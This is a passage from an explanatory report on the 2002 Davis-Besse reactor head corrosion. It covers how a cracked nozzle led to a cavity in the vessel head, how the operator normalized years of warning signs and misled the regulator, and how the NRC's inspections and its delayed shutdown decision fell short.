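# The Davis-Besse reactor head corrosion of 2002 and the limits of industry self-oversight

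## The leak, the cavity and its discovery

The Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station is a single-reactor plant on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie, about 20 miles east of Toledo. In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor found that leaking coolant had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the water inside. No radioactive material escaped in this near-accident, but *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, ranked the damage as the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

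The plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, had primary responsibility for its safety. It held the licence, ran the reactor and carried out the inspections and repairs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, writes the safety rules, licenses reactors, keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant and can order a plant to shut down. Its inspectors cannot check everything. As GAO described, they concentrate on the equipment that the agency considers most important to safety, and the agency relies on operators for much of its information, which the rules require to be complete and accurate. After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they also fund, to evaluate their own plants. INPO cannot license or close a reactor. Each of these bodies had some role in catching this kind of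 damage, but a repair crew found it by accident.

### The reactor and its lid

Davis-Besse is a pressurized water reactor. Uranium fuel in the core heats water to about 600°F, and the water stays liquid only because the system keeps it at more than 2,100 pounds per square inch, roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. Pipes carry this water to a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of water into steam that drives the turbines. The corrosion made a hole in the second of three barriers between the fuel and the outside world. The first barrier is the metal tubes around the fuel, the second is the steel vessel that holds the core and its coolant, and the third is the containment building.

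The vessel head is a domed lid of about 80 tons that bolts onto the top of the reactor vessel. It is made of low-alloy steel 6.63 inches thick. This steel is strong but corrodes, so a stainless steel lining on the inside protects it from the coolant. The designers included the lining only to prevent corrosion and did not count on it to hold pressure.

The reactor head has holes in it because the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction, enter the core from above, and their drive mechanisms sit on top of the head. At Davis-Besse, 69 metal tubes called nozzles pass through the head, and most of them carry a control rod drive. Each nozzle is about four inches across and is sealed by a weld at the head's inner surface. The nozzles are made of Alloy 600, a nickel alloy that resists ordinary corrosion well but can crack at high temperature.

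Operators also control the reaction by dissolving boric acid in the coolant, where the boron absorbs neutrons. At the strength used in a reactor, up to 2,000 parts per million, the acid does little harm to the materials around it, but in concentrated form it corrodes carbon steel. The NRC and the industry had known this for about three decades.

### From a crack to a cavity

The damage began in the nozzles, which were made of Alloy 600. A weld shrinks as it cools, leaving the metal next to it under permanent tension. Alloy 600 under such tension can slowly crack in hot reactor water, a process called primary water stress corrosion cracking. An NRC inspection team (2002) found reasons why the nozzles at Davis-Besse had cracked early. The reactor head ran at 605°F, a few degrees hotter than was typical for plants of the same design. Four of the five cracked nozzles also came from a single batch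 of metal, and nozzles from that batch had already cracked at the Oconee plant in South Carolina.

FirstEnergy's investigators, who worked with outside specialists and a representative of INPO, gave the fullest account of what happened next. The plant's vice president, Bergendahl (2002), sent their report to the NRC that April in *Confirmatory Action Letter Response*. The investigators estimated that the crack in nozzle 3, near the centre of the head, started in 1990, give or take three years. Growing at about 4 millimetres a year, it would have got through the 16-millimetre wall of the tube between 1994 and 1996. Coolant then began to seep into the very narrow gap between the nozzle and the hole it passed through.

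A seep like this does almost no harm at first. Once the water escapes the pressure of the vessel, nearly half of it flashes to steam and the hot steel boils off the rest. This leaves dry boric acid in white crystals that look like popcorn and barely corrode steel. Leaks at other plants had stayed at this stage. At Oconee, each leaking nozzle had left less than a cubic inch of crystals, from about one gallon of coolant that leaked over two years.

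Nozzle 3 went further because its crack kept growing. The crack eventually reached 1.2 inches above the weld, longer than any previously found in such a nozzle, and let more water through. Boiling takes heat, and beyond a certain flow the escaping water cooled the surrounding steel too much for all the water to boil away. Liquid collected in the gap and then on top of the head, underneath a crust of old deposits. As water evaporated, the acid grew stronger, and the air supplied the oxygen needed for corrosion. The liquid ran downhill from the nozzle and dissolved a bowl in the steel, which lengthened by about two inches a year on average. Stainless steel resists the acid, so the bowl stopped deepening at the lining and began to undercut its walls. The corrosion eventually removed about 125 cubic inches of steel, or about 35 pounds. Bergendahl's investigators offered this sequence only as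 plausible, since nobody had good data on conditions inside such a gap.

The industry had planned for much slower corrosion. In 1993 the owners of reactors of this design had assumed that a leak from a nozzle would corrode about 1.07 cubic inches of the head's steel a year, slow enough to keep the head within the structural code for at least six years. Averaged over four years, the loss at Davis-Besse was about thirty times the assumed rate. The NRC team traced the assumption to a test whose published notes included a warning that losses might grow as a cavity deepened. A more realistic test, published in November 2001, had produced corrosion rates of up to 2.37 inches a year.

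How long the corrosion lasted is disputed, which matters for judging everyone involved because a slow leak would have given them years to notice it. The NRC team concluded from rust on the reactor head and in the building's air coolers and filters that the corrosion had lasted at least four years. Exponent, an engineering consultancy working for FirstEnergy, later argued that it had progressed much faster. Powers (2007) sent Exponent's findings to the NRC in *Davis-Besse; Exponent Report Sections 2 and 10*. Laboratory tests on metal from nozzle 3 had shown cracks growing three to four times faster than the 2002 investigation assumed. Exponent therefore estimated that the leak began only around the spring of 2000, and the rapid loss of steel only in October or November 2001.

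The new crack measurements are a real reason to doubt the earlier chronology. But a leak that began in 2000 does not explain the rust particles that NRC inspectors recorded in the plant's air filters in 1999, and even in Exponent's account, the cavity was established and growing by March 2001. The faster account shortens the period in which someone could have seen the hole but does not eliminate it.

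### The discovery

An inspection for cracked nozzles exposed the cavity. In the spring of 2001, inspections at Oconee had found cracks running around the nozzles, which could cause a nozzle to break off. The NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year, but it let FirstEnergy wait until Davis-Besse shut down to refuel on 16 February 2002.

FirstEnergy tested all 69 nozzles with ultrasound. On 27 February it told the NRC that nozzles 1, 2 and 3 had cracks all the way through the wall. Two others had shallower cracks, and the company decided to repair all five. The NRC's staff had expected cracking on about that scale.

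The repair meant boring out the lower part of each nozzle from underneath. According to the NRC team, on 5 March the machine working on nozzle 3 unexpectedly turned 15 degrees. The crew stopped and removed the machine and found that the nozzle had tilted and was resting against its neighbour, although more than six inches of solid steel should have been holding it in place. The next day workers removed the nozzle and used hot, high-pressure water to dissolve the boric acid on top of the head, which exposed the cavity underneath.

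The amount of acid to be dissolved is usually put at 900 pounds. This is a rough estimate, because FirstEnergy's engineers judged the depth of the crust from inspection videotapes and assumed its density. Bergendahl's investigators calculated that it would have taken about 20,000 gallons of coolant to leave that much acid behind, and the ventilation system had carried off additional acid.

Sources disagree about the date of the discovery, but most put it between 5 and 7 March. The NRC's inspection team dated the loose nozzle to 5 March and the cavity to 6 March. The NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* dates both a day later, and GAO also gives 7 March. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* gives 5 March, while its *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) gives 8 March in one passage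 and 7 March in another. Some of the differences probably depend on whether a source counts the tilted nozzle or the sight of the cavity as the discovery.

The cavity lay on the downhill side of nozzle 3. It was five to seven inches long and four to five inches wide, about the size of a pineapple. The bare lining at the bottom was 0.24 to 0.38 inches thick, and coolant pressure had pushed it about an eighth of an inch up into the cavity. Laboratory examination later found a network of cracks about two inches long in the lining, the deepest of which went 40 percent of the way through. A second, much smaller cavity had started beside nozzle 2.

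### What the lining was holding back

If the lining had burst, reactor water would have escaped through the top of the vessel in a loss-of-coolant accident. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, so emergency pumps have to replace the lost water. They draw first from a storage tank and, when that runs low, recirculate the spilled water from the sump, a pit at the bottom of the containment building.

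During the shutdown, FirstEnergy found that the recirculation stage might have failed at Davis-Besse. Debris and substandard coatings inside the building could have blocked the screen over the sump, and debris in the water could have ruined the high-pressure pumps. GAO concluded that if the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted and radioactive material would have reached the environment. The NRC (2004) was more guarded about a release, noting that the containment was undamaged and giving no estimate of the likelihood.

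The NRC estimated the chance of core damage using a probabilistic risk assessment, which multiplies the probabilities of successive failures. Its analysts did not know the head's exact condition from month to month, so they considered what could have happened during the year before the discovery. In the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005), the sequence that contributed most to the risk starts with a large break (probability 0.03). The sump then fails (0.2) and the operators fail to recover from that (0.8), giving the whole sequence a probability of about 0.005. Smaller breaks and other sequences brought the total probability of core damage to 6 in 1,000 over the year.

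The estimated risk was six times the NRC's threshold for a "significant" precursor to an accident. By the agency's count, only four events since 1979 had ranked higher, including Three Mile Island and a 1985 failure at Davis-Besse. The estimate combines problems with the reactor head, the sump and the pumps, and the hole in the head alone would have scored lower. The estimate is also uncertain, ranging from the low thousandths to the low hundredths when the analysts varied their assumptions.

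The NRC's research office preliminarily estimated that the lining would have lasted another 2 to 13 months of operation after 16 February 2002, with a median of 5 (Thadani, 2004, *Update on Structural Integrity Assessment of Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head*). Oak Ridge National Laboratory had tested eleven discs of similar lining metal, most of them with cracks cut into them, to learn how such a layer fails. Analysts then modelled the real cavity on a computer, treating the network of cracks as one crack two inches long and a tenth of an inch deep. In the model, the lining failed at between 2,700 and 3,300 pounds per square inch, compared with a normal operating pressure of 2,165.

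The estimated time to failure was much less certain than the estimated failure pressure. It depended on how fast the cavity and the cracks were growing, which nobody had measured, so the analysts relied on expert opinion. They also assumed that the cavity was still growing, which Thadani listed among the significant uncertainties. A shallower crack raised the median to 8 months. By September, Kirk (2004) was reporting a range of 2 to 22 months in *Reports Detailing Structural Analysis of Corrosion Wastage at Davis Besse*. Kirk added that the cracks showed no sign of tearing, which would have had to precede any failure, and inferred that the lining was unlikely to have failed in the near term.

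On these estimates, the lining would probably have survived until 31 March 2002, the shutdown date FirstEnergy had originally wanted. If the plant had restarted with the cavity undetected, it would have run for about two more years before the next refuelling, which is longer than the upper end of even the wider range.

### Shutdown and restart

On 13 March 2002 the NRC issued a letter requiring its approval for any restart. FirstEnergy bought and installed a new vessel head for $47 million, replaced the plant's management and reworked the programmes that should have caught the corrosion. The NRC approved the restart in March 2004, two years after the discovery. By GAO's figures, the shutdown had by then cost the company about $640 million. About $293 million of that went on operations, maintenance and capital projects, including the new head, and $348 million went on electricity to replace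 the plant's lost output. An ordinary refuelling stop at the plant cost about $60 million.

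## The operator: how warning signs became routine

For more than three years before the corrosion was discovered, the leak left traces in the plant's leak measurements, air coolers and radiation monitors, and on the reactor head itself. FirstEnergy employees recorded these traces, found an explanation for each and kept the plant running. In the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, agency staff who reviewed the event in 2002 concluded that it was preventable. One reason they gave was that the plant had not made sure safety problems got proper attention.

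### Leaks, coolers and filters

Every reactor of this type loses a little coolant. Operators call the loss unidentified leakage when they cannot trace its source. The rules at Davis-Besse allowed up to 1 gallon per minute of unidentified leakage but none through the reactor vessel or its nozzles, so the source of a leak mattered even when the rate was below the limit.

By GAO's figures, unidentified leakage was about 0.06 gallons per minute or less between 1995 and mid-1998. It then climbed to as much as 0.8, mostly because a relief valve was leaking and engineers had cut its drain line while they studied a suspected design problem. They reconnected the drain in May 1999, but the rate settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons per minute, several times the old level. Staff searched the containment building for the source but did not find it. They decided it was probably the flanges, the bolted joints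 above the head that connect the control rod drives to the nozzles.

The leak rate alone could not have exposed a cracked nozzle, but the boric acid left by a leak was much easier to notice than the lost water. The NRC inspection team calculated that a leak of 0.001 gallons per minute, far too small for the plant's instruments to detect, would leave about 15 pounds of boric acid near the head in a year.

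Much of the boric acid collected on the air coolers, banks of finned tubes that cool the containment building. Steam from a leak condenses on them and leaves the acid behind. Staff had seldom needed to clean the coolers before 1998, but they cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. (The inspection team's list adds up to 27.) The relief valve could explain some of the early cleanings, although the steam it released carried relatively little boron. It could not explain why the coolers needed cleaning again in June and July 1999, after the repair, or why the acid had turned the colour of rust. Staff attributed the colour to corrosion on the coolers themselves and to the age of the acid.

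Cleaning became a regular job. The engineer responsible told the NRC task force that he filed the paperwork for the next cleaning as soon as the last one ended. Other maintenance crews began to plan their work around the cleaning trips.

The radiation monitors, which sample the building's air for signs of leaking coolant, had similar trouble. Their filters normally lasted a month, but from May 1999 staff were changing them every one to three weeks, and by November sometimes every day or two. Clogged filters and related faults put the monitors out of service hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002. The filters had also begun to collect a yellowish-brown material, which FirstEnergy sent to an outside laboratory. In November 1999, more than two years before the corrosion was discovered, the laboratory came close to the right explanation. It identified the material as iron oxide, so fine that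 it had probably come from "a very small steam leak".

FirstEnergy mostly tried to keep the monitors working. Staff installed large air filters in the building, moved the monitors' air intakes and eventually removed an iodine detector that clogged easily. The company also asked the NRC to relax a rule that could force a shutdown within six hours if both sets of monitors were out of service. The agency agreed in November 1999.

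### The uncleaned head

The best way to find a leaking nozzle was to look for fresh acid on the head, which worked only if workers had removed the old acid first. The plant's procedure required them to clean off the acid and check the steel for corrosion, and it warned that rust-stained acid was a likely sign of damage. But workers could see and clean the head only through 5-by-7-inch holes around its edge, using cameras and tools on poles, and they could not reach the centre properly.

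In 1996 an engineer reported that the camera could cover only 50 to 60 percent of the head, and that it was hard to tell whether the boric acid came from flanges or a cracked nozzle. Managers agreed that cracking would be serious but judged its probability "relatively low", and asked staff to remove the acid as best they could. In 1998 rust-brown deposits covered areas near the centre, and staff used the 1996 evaluation to justify leaving them. By April 2000 the deposits were more than an inch thick over much of the head. On the inspection videotape workers talk of "mountains" of boron, and they needed crowbars to break up the deposits.

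Leaking flanges could not explain the boric acid deposits on the reactor head. Staff had found no leaking flanges in 1996 and only one in 1998, yet the deposits kept growing. In 2000 they listed the flange above nozzle 3 as leaking, although the acid was underneath it and not on its sides, which suggested a leak from below.

Workers began washing the head with hot water that spring, but the washing equipment was gone after the first day, and nobody had consulted the engineer in charge. The head went back onto the reactor on schedule with a thick layer of acid still around the central nozzles. Yet the work order described the job as "performed without deviations", and the plant's quality auditors praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in cleaning the head. The NRC task force learned that the auditors had relied on a written report and had not looked at the head, the cleaning or the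 videotapes.

Larger openings in the structure around the head would have made it much easier to inspect and clean. Staff first proposed cutting them in 1990. Managers cancelled the project in 1992, an engineer revived it in 1994, and the company then deferred it at least 11 times. By 1994 only one other plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer still lacked them. The task force attributed the delay mainly to cost. The last deferral, from 2002 to the next refuelling, was part of an effort to meet spending targets.

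FirstEnergy had also cut its engineering staff from 218 in 1991 to 123 in 2001, while engineering spending fell by almost 60 percent after adjusting for inflation. The task force did not examine the effects of these cuts in detail. But engineers and managers said in interviews that problems sometimes went unreported because whoever reported a problem often had to fix it.

### Normalization of deviance

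The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed a theory of this kind of failure by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas burned through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had known for years that gas was damaging the rubber seals in these joints. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan described a cycle in which engineers found damage, formally acknowledged the risk, analysed it and judged it acceptable. Shuttles kept flying, and each safe return made the next round of damage easier to accept.

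Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The people involved followed their organisation's rules and sincerely believed their own conclusions. Vaughan argued against the popular view that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the launch schedule.

The air coolers at Davis-Besse fit this pattern closely. Staff had assessed acid on the coolers in 1992 and concluded that they would still work in an accident, partly because the steam would wash them clean. No tests or calculations supported this, but staff relied on the same assessment when the acid returned in 1998. The NRC task force wrote that symptoms of leakage became "so much a part of the normal routine" that nobody corrected the causes. The radiation monitors also fit, and FirstEnergy had the formal rule for them changed. The leak rate is a weaker example, because it stayed within the limit and was unusual only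 compared with the plant's own history.

The handling of the head fits the theory only partly. Staff used the 1996 evaluation as a precedent in 1998, much as NASA had used earlier flights, and they told NRC inspectors that acid had been on the head for years without causing problems. But the shuttle engineers had recovered and studied the damaged seals, while FirstEnergy's staff never saw the steel under the central deposits and skipped evaluations that their own procedure required. The delay in adding the access openings fits the theory least. Managers recorded that safety did not require the openings, but the delay looks more like an ordinary decision to save money.

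FirstEnergy also stressed that its staff had been sincerely mistaken. In August 2002, after reporting on the physical cause, the company completed a second report on why staff had failed to notice the damage. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it concluded that they had relied too heavily on the belief that nozzle leaks were unlikely. They knew that cracks would come eventually but expected older plants to have them first. FirstEnergy also admitted to "shallow cause analyses" that dealt with symptoms. The NRC replied that unacceptable events are always improbable, and that staff had gone further and assumed that a leak "can't happen".

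### What FirstEnergy told the NRC

The company's statements in the autumn of 2001 are harder to explain as honest mistakes. After the cracks at Oconee, the NRC asked operators to describe their past inspections. FirstEnergy replied in September and October that acid had blocked the view of four nozzles at the centre of the head since 1996. According to its own records, the problem was much larger. The engineer had reported in 1996 that the camera could not reach 40 to 50 percent of the head.

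On 30 October the company added that a crack in one of those four nozzles would probably leave no visible acid, because they fitted so tightly in the head. The calculated overlap between nozzle and head was at most 0.000025 inches, but the manufacturing tolerances were more than ten times larger. The NRC inspection team called the conclusion unrealistic.

In January 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects, and in return prosecutors deferred criminal charges. According to the NRC's 2014 digest, the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the agency while trying to persuade it that the plant could safely run beyond 31 December 2001. The NRC separately fined the company $5.45 million for failings that included poor control of boric acid corrosion.

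Prosecutors also charged Andrew Siemaszko, Rodney Cook and David Geisen, the plant's manager of design engineering, with concealment and false statements. Jurors acquitted Cook and convicted Geisen and Siemaszko on three counts each. Both received three years' probation, with fines of $7,500 for Geisen and $4,500 for Siemaszko. An appeals court upheld their convictions in July 2010. The NRC dates both convictions to 30 October 2007, but the two men appealed nine months apart, which suggests they had separate trials.

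The NRC's own cases against individuals had mixed results. The agency issued orders imposing five-year bans from NRC-licensed work on Geisen, Siemaszko and two colleagues, Dale Miller and Steven Moffitt. Miller and Moffitt settled in 2006, and Siemaszko accepted his ban in 2009. Geisen challenged his ban and won. The licensing board found that the agency had not shown, even on the balance of probabilities, that he knew the information was false, and the NRC's commissioners upheld the decision. A jury had convicted Geisen under the stricter criminal standard, so what he knew remains in dispute.

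The company's admission is still strong evidence of deception in 2001, although it does not mean that anyone knew about the cavity. Deception better explains why the NRC did not get a full account of the acid on the head when deciding whether the plant could keep running, while normalization of deviance better explains why the acid stayed there through three refuelling shutdowns.

### The hindsight objection

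The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 503rd Meeting* (2003) records a June 2003 workshop where the agency's panel of outside reactor safety advisers discussed how signs often look obvious in hindsight. David Collins, an engineering analyst at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, told the panel that the safety culture at Davis-Besse was "probably no worse than many other plants". He cited a Davis-Besse manager's statement that the plant's operators had one of the lowest error rates in the country. The NRC had also been reporting that the plant's culture was acceptable. Collins argued that nobody could say Davis-Besse was unusually bad without a baseline for the whole industry.

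Dana Powers, a member of the panel, wanted a measure of safety culture that could predict which plants would have accidents. "I always find something after the fact," Powers said. Collins suggested ranking plants by the number and risk of their unresolved long-term problems, on the assumption that such problems eventually lead to accidents. Powers asked whether anything supported that assumption, and Collins could only propose research. Thomas Murley, a safety consultant, pointed out that plants with a poor culture would examine themselves and report that they were fine.

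Powers's objection is a good one against general claims about culture, but it is much weaker against the particular signs at Davis-Besse, because the industry had written down years earlier what they could mean. In April 1995 the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, published a guidebook on boric acid corrosion. To find leaks smaller than about 0.1 gallons per minute, it recommended watching for declining air cooler performance and considering tests for boric acid in the water that condensed on the coolers. It also mentioned high particle readings in the building's air. The NRC task force noted that the coolers and the air monitoring were both chronic problems at Davis-Besse.

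Two leaks in 1987 had also contradicted the belief that acid on a hot head would stay dry and harmless. The leaks, at Turkey Point 4 in Florida and Salem 2 in New Jersey, caused much more corrosion than expected because the acid was in solution rather than dry crystals. Staff at Davis-Besse were generally unaware of the lessons from these cases.

Davis-Besse had its own examples of acid damage too. In 1992 the plant put off repairing a leaking vent connection for a year, and acid ate more than an inch into the metal. In 1998 acid dissolved one nut on a valve and most of another. Some staff then had an hour of training, followed by a test that included a question about red-brown acid as a sign of corrosion. In May 2001 a Davis-Besse engineer presented the lessons of the valve leak at an industry workshop, ending with a slide that read "May your boric acid always be white!"

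Some of the staff's mistakes were reasonable at the time. Industry analyses had predicted that the outer nozzles would crack before the central ones, and that Oconee would have trouble before Davis-Besse did. NRC inspectors knew of many of the same signs and did not pursue them either. Nobody at the plant could have been expected to predict a cavity of that size, but following their own procedure would have meant cleaning the head and checking the steel underneath.

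### After the discovery

FirstEnergy replaced the plant's managers, but the workforce's habits changed more slowly. As part of its restart plan, the company commissioned an independent review of the plant's safety culture. In February 2003, nearly a year after the discovery, consultants surveyed 661 of the plant's 830 permanent staff and interviewed 88 people. The results appeared in Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003).

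The consultants looked for five characteristics, including clear accountability for safety and a habit of learning from experience, and found them "not yet clearly evident". The plant still had no systematic way to learn from its own past or from other plants. Many interviewees, including some senior leaders, confused a good safety culture with the freedom to report problems. These findings rest largely on employees' opinions of their own workplace. The consultants also knew what had happened there, so Powers's worry about hindsight applies to their findings too.

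The NRC's restart order required outside assessments of the plant every year for five years, and in 2009 the agency accepted that FirstEnergy had met its conditions. After the plant shut down to refuel on 28 February 2010, ultrasonic tests found that the replacement head had also cracked, with flaws in 24 nozzles. This time there was only a little boric acid, and it had not weakened the head. The NRC attributed the early cracking largely to a slightly higher head temperature than expected, said that poor metal structure had probably contributed, and required the company to replace the head again in 2011. FirstEnergy caught these cracks before they did serious damage, but in an inspection that the NRC required, so the episode is better evidence for compulsory inspections than for a change in the company's habits.

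## The regulator: missed signs and the delayed shutdown

The NRC had two inspectors based at Davis-Besse while the corrosion spread. In November 2001 the agency drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then let the plant run seven weeks past the deadline. Critics see both episodes as regulatory deference, in which a regulator relies on a company's judgement or information when it could check for itself. The NRC has admitted that its inspections fell short but has defended the decision to wait.

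### What the inspectors saw

The resident inspectors knew that the leak rate had risen, that staff kept cleaning the air coolers and that rust was collecting in the filters. NRC inspection reports in 1999 called these problems a "distraction to plant personnel" and credited FirstEnergy with trying hard to explain them.

The best chance to find the damage came during the refuelling shutdown of April 2000. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown one of the inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the reactor head. The inspector told GAO that he did not remember this but had no reason to doubt it. He also said the photographs would not have worried him, because he did not know what rust and acid on the head might mean. The second inspector said he had quite possibly read the report and would have assumed the company would clean the head before restarting. FirstEnergy recorded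 the cleaning as done. The inspectors, who had hundreds of company reports to deal with each month, did not follow it up.

NRC staff had concluded in a December 1994 internal memo that coolant leaking through a cracked nozzle could corrode the head, although they expected the corrosion to take at least six to nine years to threaten the structure. Yet the regional inspector who oversaw the head inspection in 2000 did not know of the NRC's bulletins and letters on boric acid, even though the agency sent operators only about six such documents a year on all subjects. Regulators abroad had taken nozzle cracks more seriously. France required such extensive inspections that plant operators found it cheaper to replace their reactor heads.

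The NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, who investigates the agency's own conduct, blamed poor communication. In an October 2003 report on the 2000 shutdown, his office found that headquarters had not told the regional offices what it required of operators, and that a regional manager had not passed on the resident inspector's account of conditions at the plant. Regional inspection reports had recorded the leakage and corrosion, but managers did not discuss them when reviewing the plant's performance. In *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, Bell (2004) argued that better-informed inspectors would have recognised the significance of FirstEnergy's report on the acid.

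The NRC's staff agreed that the failure was institutional but disagreed about its cause. In an April 2004 memo, which the NRC (2004) attached to its comments on GAO's report, they argued that the inspectors had passed on plenty of information, but that nobody who received it understood it because everyone assumed the acid would be a dry powder. The 1994 memo supports Bell, since it shows that some staff had understood the danger, at least in outline.

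### A good performer

The NRC also scrutinised FirstEnergy less because of its good reputation. It rated the company a good performer throughout the years of corrosion, and regional managers spent much less time on plants rated as good performers. They were busy with troubled plants elsewhere, and the post of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant during the refuelling shutdowns of 1998 and 2000. The NRC's inspection hours fell by more than a third between 1995 and 2001.

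In 2000 the NRC introduced an inspection system, the Reactor Oversight Process, to concentrate on the problems that posed the most risk. It rated plants by colour, using inspection findings and performance figures that the operators reported themselves. Inspectors could now report only findings of more than minor significance. The leak at Davis-Besse was below the legal limit, so inspectors stopped reporting it. The plant received only green ratings, the best available, until workers found the cavity.

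The NRC also stopped using its procedure for inspecting boric acid programmes, which inspectors had rarely had time to use. In 1999 it had cited FirstEnergy for weaknesses in its boric acid programme after acid damaged a valve. Inspectors approved the company's completed and planned improvements but never returned to check the planned ones. This is the clearest case of deference among the missed signs, because the NRC already knew that the programme had failed once.

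In its reply to GAO, the NRC stressed that it must rely heavily on operators for accurate information. Its task force had concluded that accurate answers from FirstEnergy in the autumn of 2001 might have exposed the damage a few months sooner. GAO responded that the NRC had chosen to rely on the company and could have asked for more information about the head. GAO has the better argument, because the false statements of 2001 cannot explain why the NRC missed the signs in 1999 and 2000.

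### The deadline and the draft order

The NRC turned its attention to the nozzles after the discoveries at Oconee. Inspectors had seen cracks along the length of nozzles before and considered them a limited danger because they expected a leak to reveal them in time. Some of the cracks at Oconee ran around the nozzles instead. If a crack went all the way around, the coolant pressure could eject the nozzle from the head and cause a loss-of-coolant accident.

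On 3 August 2001 the NRC sent a bulletin to the operators of all 69 pressurized water reactors. It ranked 12 of the reactors, including Davis-Besse, as already cracked or highly susceptible. Their operators were to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. The staff had chosen the date to give companies five months to arrange a shutdown and book scarce inspection equipment. They therefore had no good answer when the commissioners' assistants later asked why running Davis-Besse on 5 January would be more dangerous than on 31 December.

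Ten of the 12 reactors met the deadline. The NRC gave another, D.C. Cook 2, until 19 January because it had already been shut down for about a month that autumn. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse's refuelling shutdown at the end of March.

The NRC had no specific guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant, so its staff borrowed five principles from its guidance on changes to operating licences. The plant had to:

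- meet the existing regulations
- keep several independent layers of protection
- keep adequate safety margins
- add little to the risk of core damage
- monitor the condition of the equipment.

In September the staff concluded that Davis-Besse met only the first. The existing inspection rules did not require operators to remove the insulation above the head, so an operator could follow them without ever seeing all the nozzles.

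The official in charge of reactor regulation sent a draft shutdown order to superiors on 16 November, with a memo stating that the NRC could not assure "adequate protection of the public health and safety" without the inspections. The agency's lawyers had no objection. On 21 November the agency's top manager forwarded the order to the commissioners, who lead the NRC, and told them that the staff intended to issue it after at least five working days.

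The staff kept negotiating in the meantime. According to *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (NRC Inspector General, 2002), a senior NRC manager telephoned FirstEnergy's president on about 27 November, told him about the order and asked what the company could do to avoid it. By that afternoon, FirstEnergy had offered to shut down by 16 February, the earliest date it could get new fuel, and to inspect every nozzle. Until then, it would lower the coolant temperature from 605°F to 598°F to slow the cracking, do less maintenance on the emergency systems so that they stayed available, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed.

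Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met on 28 November to discuss the offer. In a first vote, on whether to accept the offer or issue the order, three people chose the order. For a second vote, the manager running the meeting asked only whether anyone expected a nozzle to break off, or another serious safety event, before 16 February, and nobody did. The three dissenters later told the head of reactor regulation that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and the NRC accepted the offer.

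Some of the concessions were worth little. One NRC official called the company's measures "window dressing", because seven weeks at a slightly lower temperature would hardly affect the cracks. The staff valued the dedicated operator more, but learned after accepting the offer that FirstEnergy meant to give the task to someone with other duties. The staff kept no record of who attended the meeting or how they voted, and did not send the company their written reasons until December 2002, a year late.

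### Proof of a leak

Under the plant's licence, a single confirmed leak through a nozzle would have forced a shutdown. The circumstantial evidence of a leak was strong. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles, and FirstEnergy itself estimated that Davis-Besse had between one and nine leaking nozzles. But many NRC staff told the Inspector General that they would not act without absolute proof of a violation. Only an inspection could provide that proof, and the plant had to shut down to be inspected. GAO called this a Catch-22, citing the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The group argued that the NRC would probably never order a shutdown if it always needed irrefutable proof.

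The law did not demand so much, because the NRC can act whenever it lacks "reasonable assurance" that a plant is safe, and the draft order relied on that standard. In the Commission's rebuttal, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, Chairman Meserve (2003) accused the Inspector General of confusing the two standards. He argued that only an order based on a licence violation would have needed a confirmed leak, and that the staff had never planned such an order.

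Meserve was right about the draft order, but this makes the staff's demand for proof harder to defend, because they had a legal route that did not require it. One senior official told the Inspector General that the agency was also cautious because litigation was very burdensome, so it tried to prepare cases it was sure to win. The NRC had only once ordered an operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after control room staff at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania fell asleep on duty.

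A court fight was unlikely in any case. FirstEnergy's president told the Inspector General that the plant would have shut down voluntarily before the deadline if the NRC's technical staff had remained unconvinced, and that a telephone call would have been enough. The head of reactor regulation confirmed that the company had told the agency this. He also claimed that he had never been ready to issue the order, because he lacked a regulatory basis for it. Meserve replied that no senior colleague remembered him raising such doubts, and that the NRC would certainly have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date.

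### The risk estimate

By late November the staff still counted four of the five principles as not explicitly met, but the exception had changed. They now counted the risk of core damage, which had failed the test in September, as the one that passed. (The NRC later maintained that the plant had met the first four, and that monitoring was irrelevant over so short a period.)

The staff's estimate multiplied two numbers. They put the chance of a nozzle failing and causing a loss-of-coolant accident at 0.02 per year, or 1 in 50. For the chance that such an accident would damage the core, they used FirstEnergy's figure of 0.0027, or about 1 in 370:

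0.02 per year × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year

The calculated increase in core damage frequency was 5.4 in 100,000 per year, which roughly doubled the plant's normal frequency. Under its guidelines for licence changes, the NRC generally refuses any change that adds more than 1 in 100,000 per year.

However, the plant would run for only seven more weeks, and 7/52 of the annual figure is about 7 in a million. The NRC reported 5 in a million because its staff treated seven weeks as a tenth of a year and then lowered the result from 5.4 to 5, citing uncertainties.

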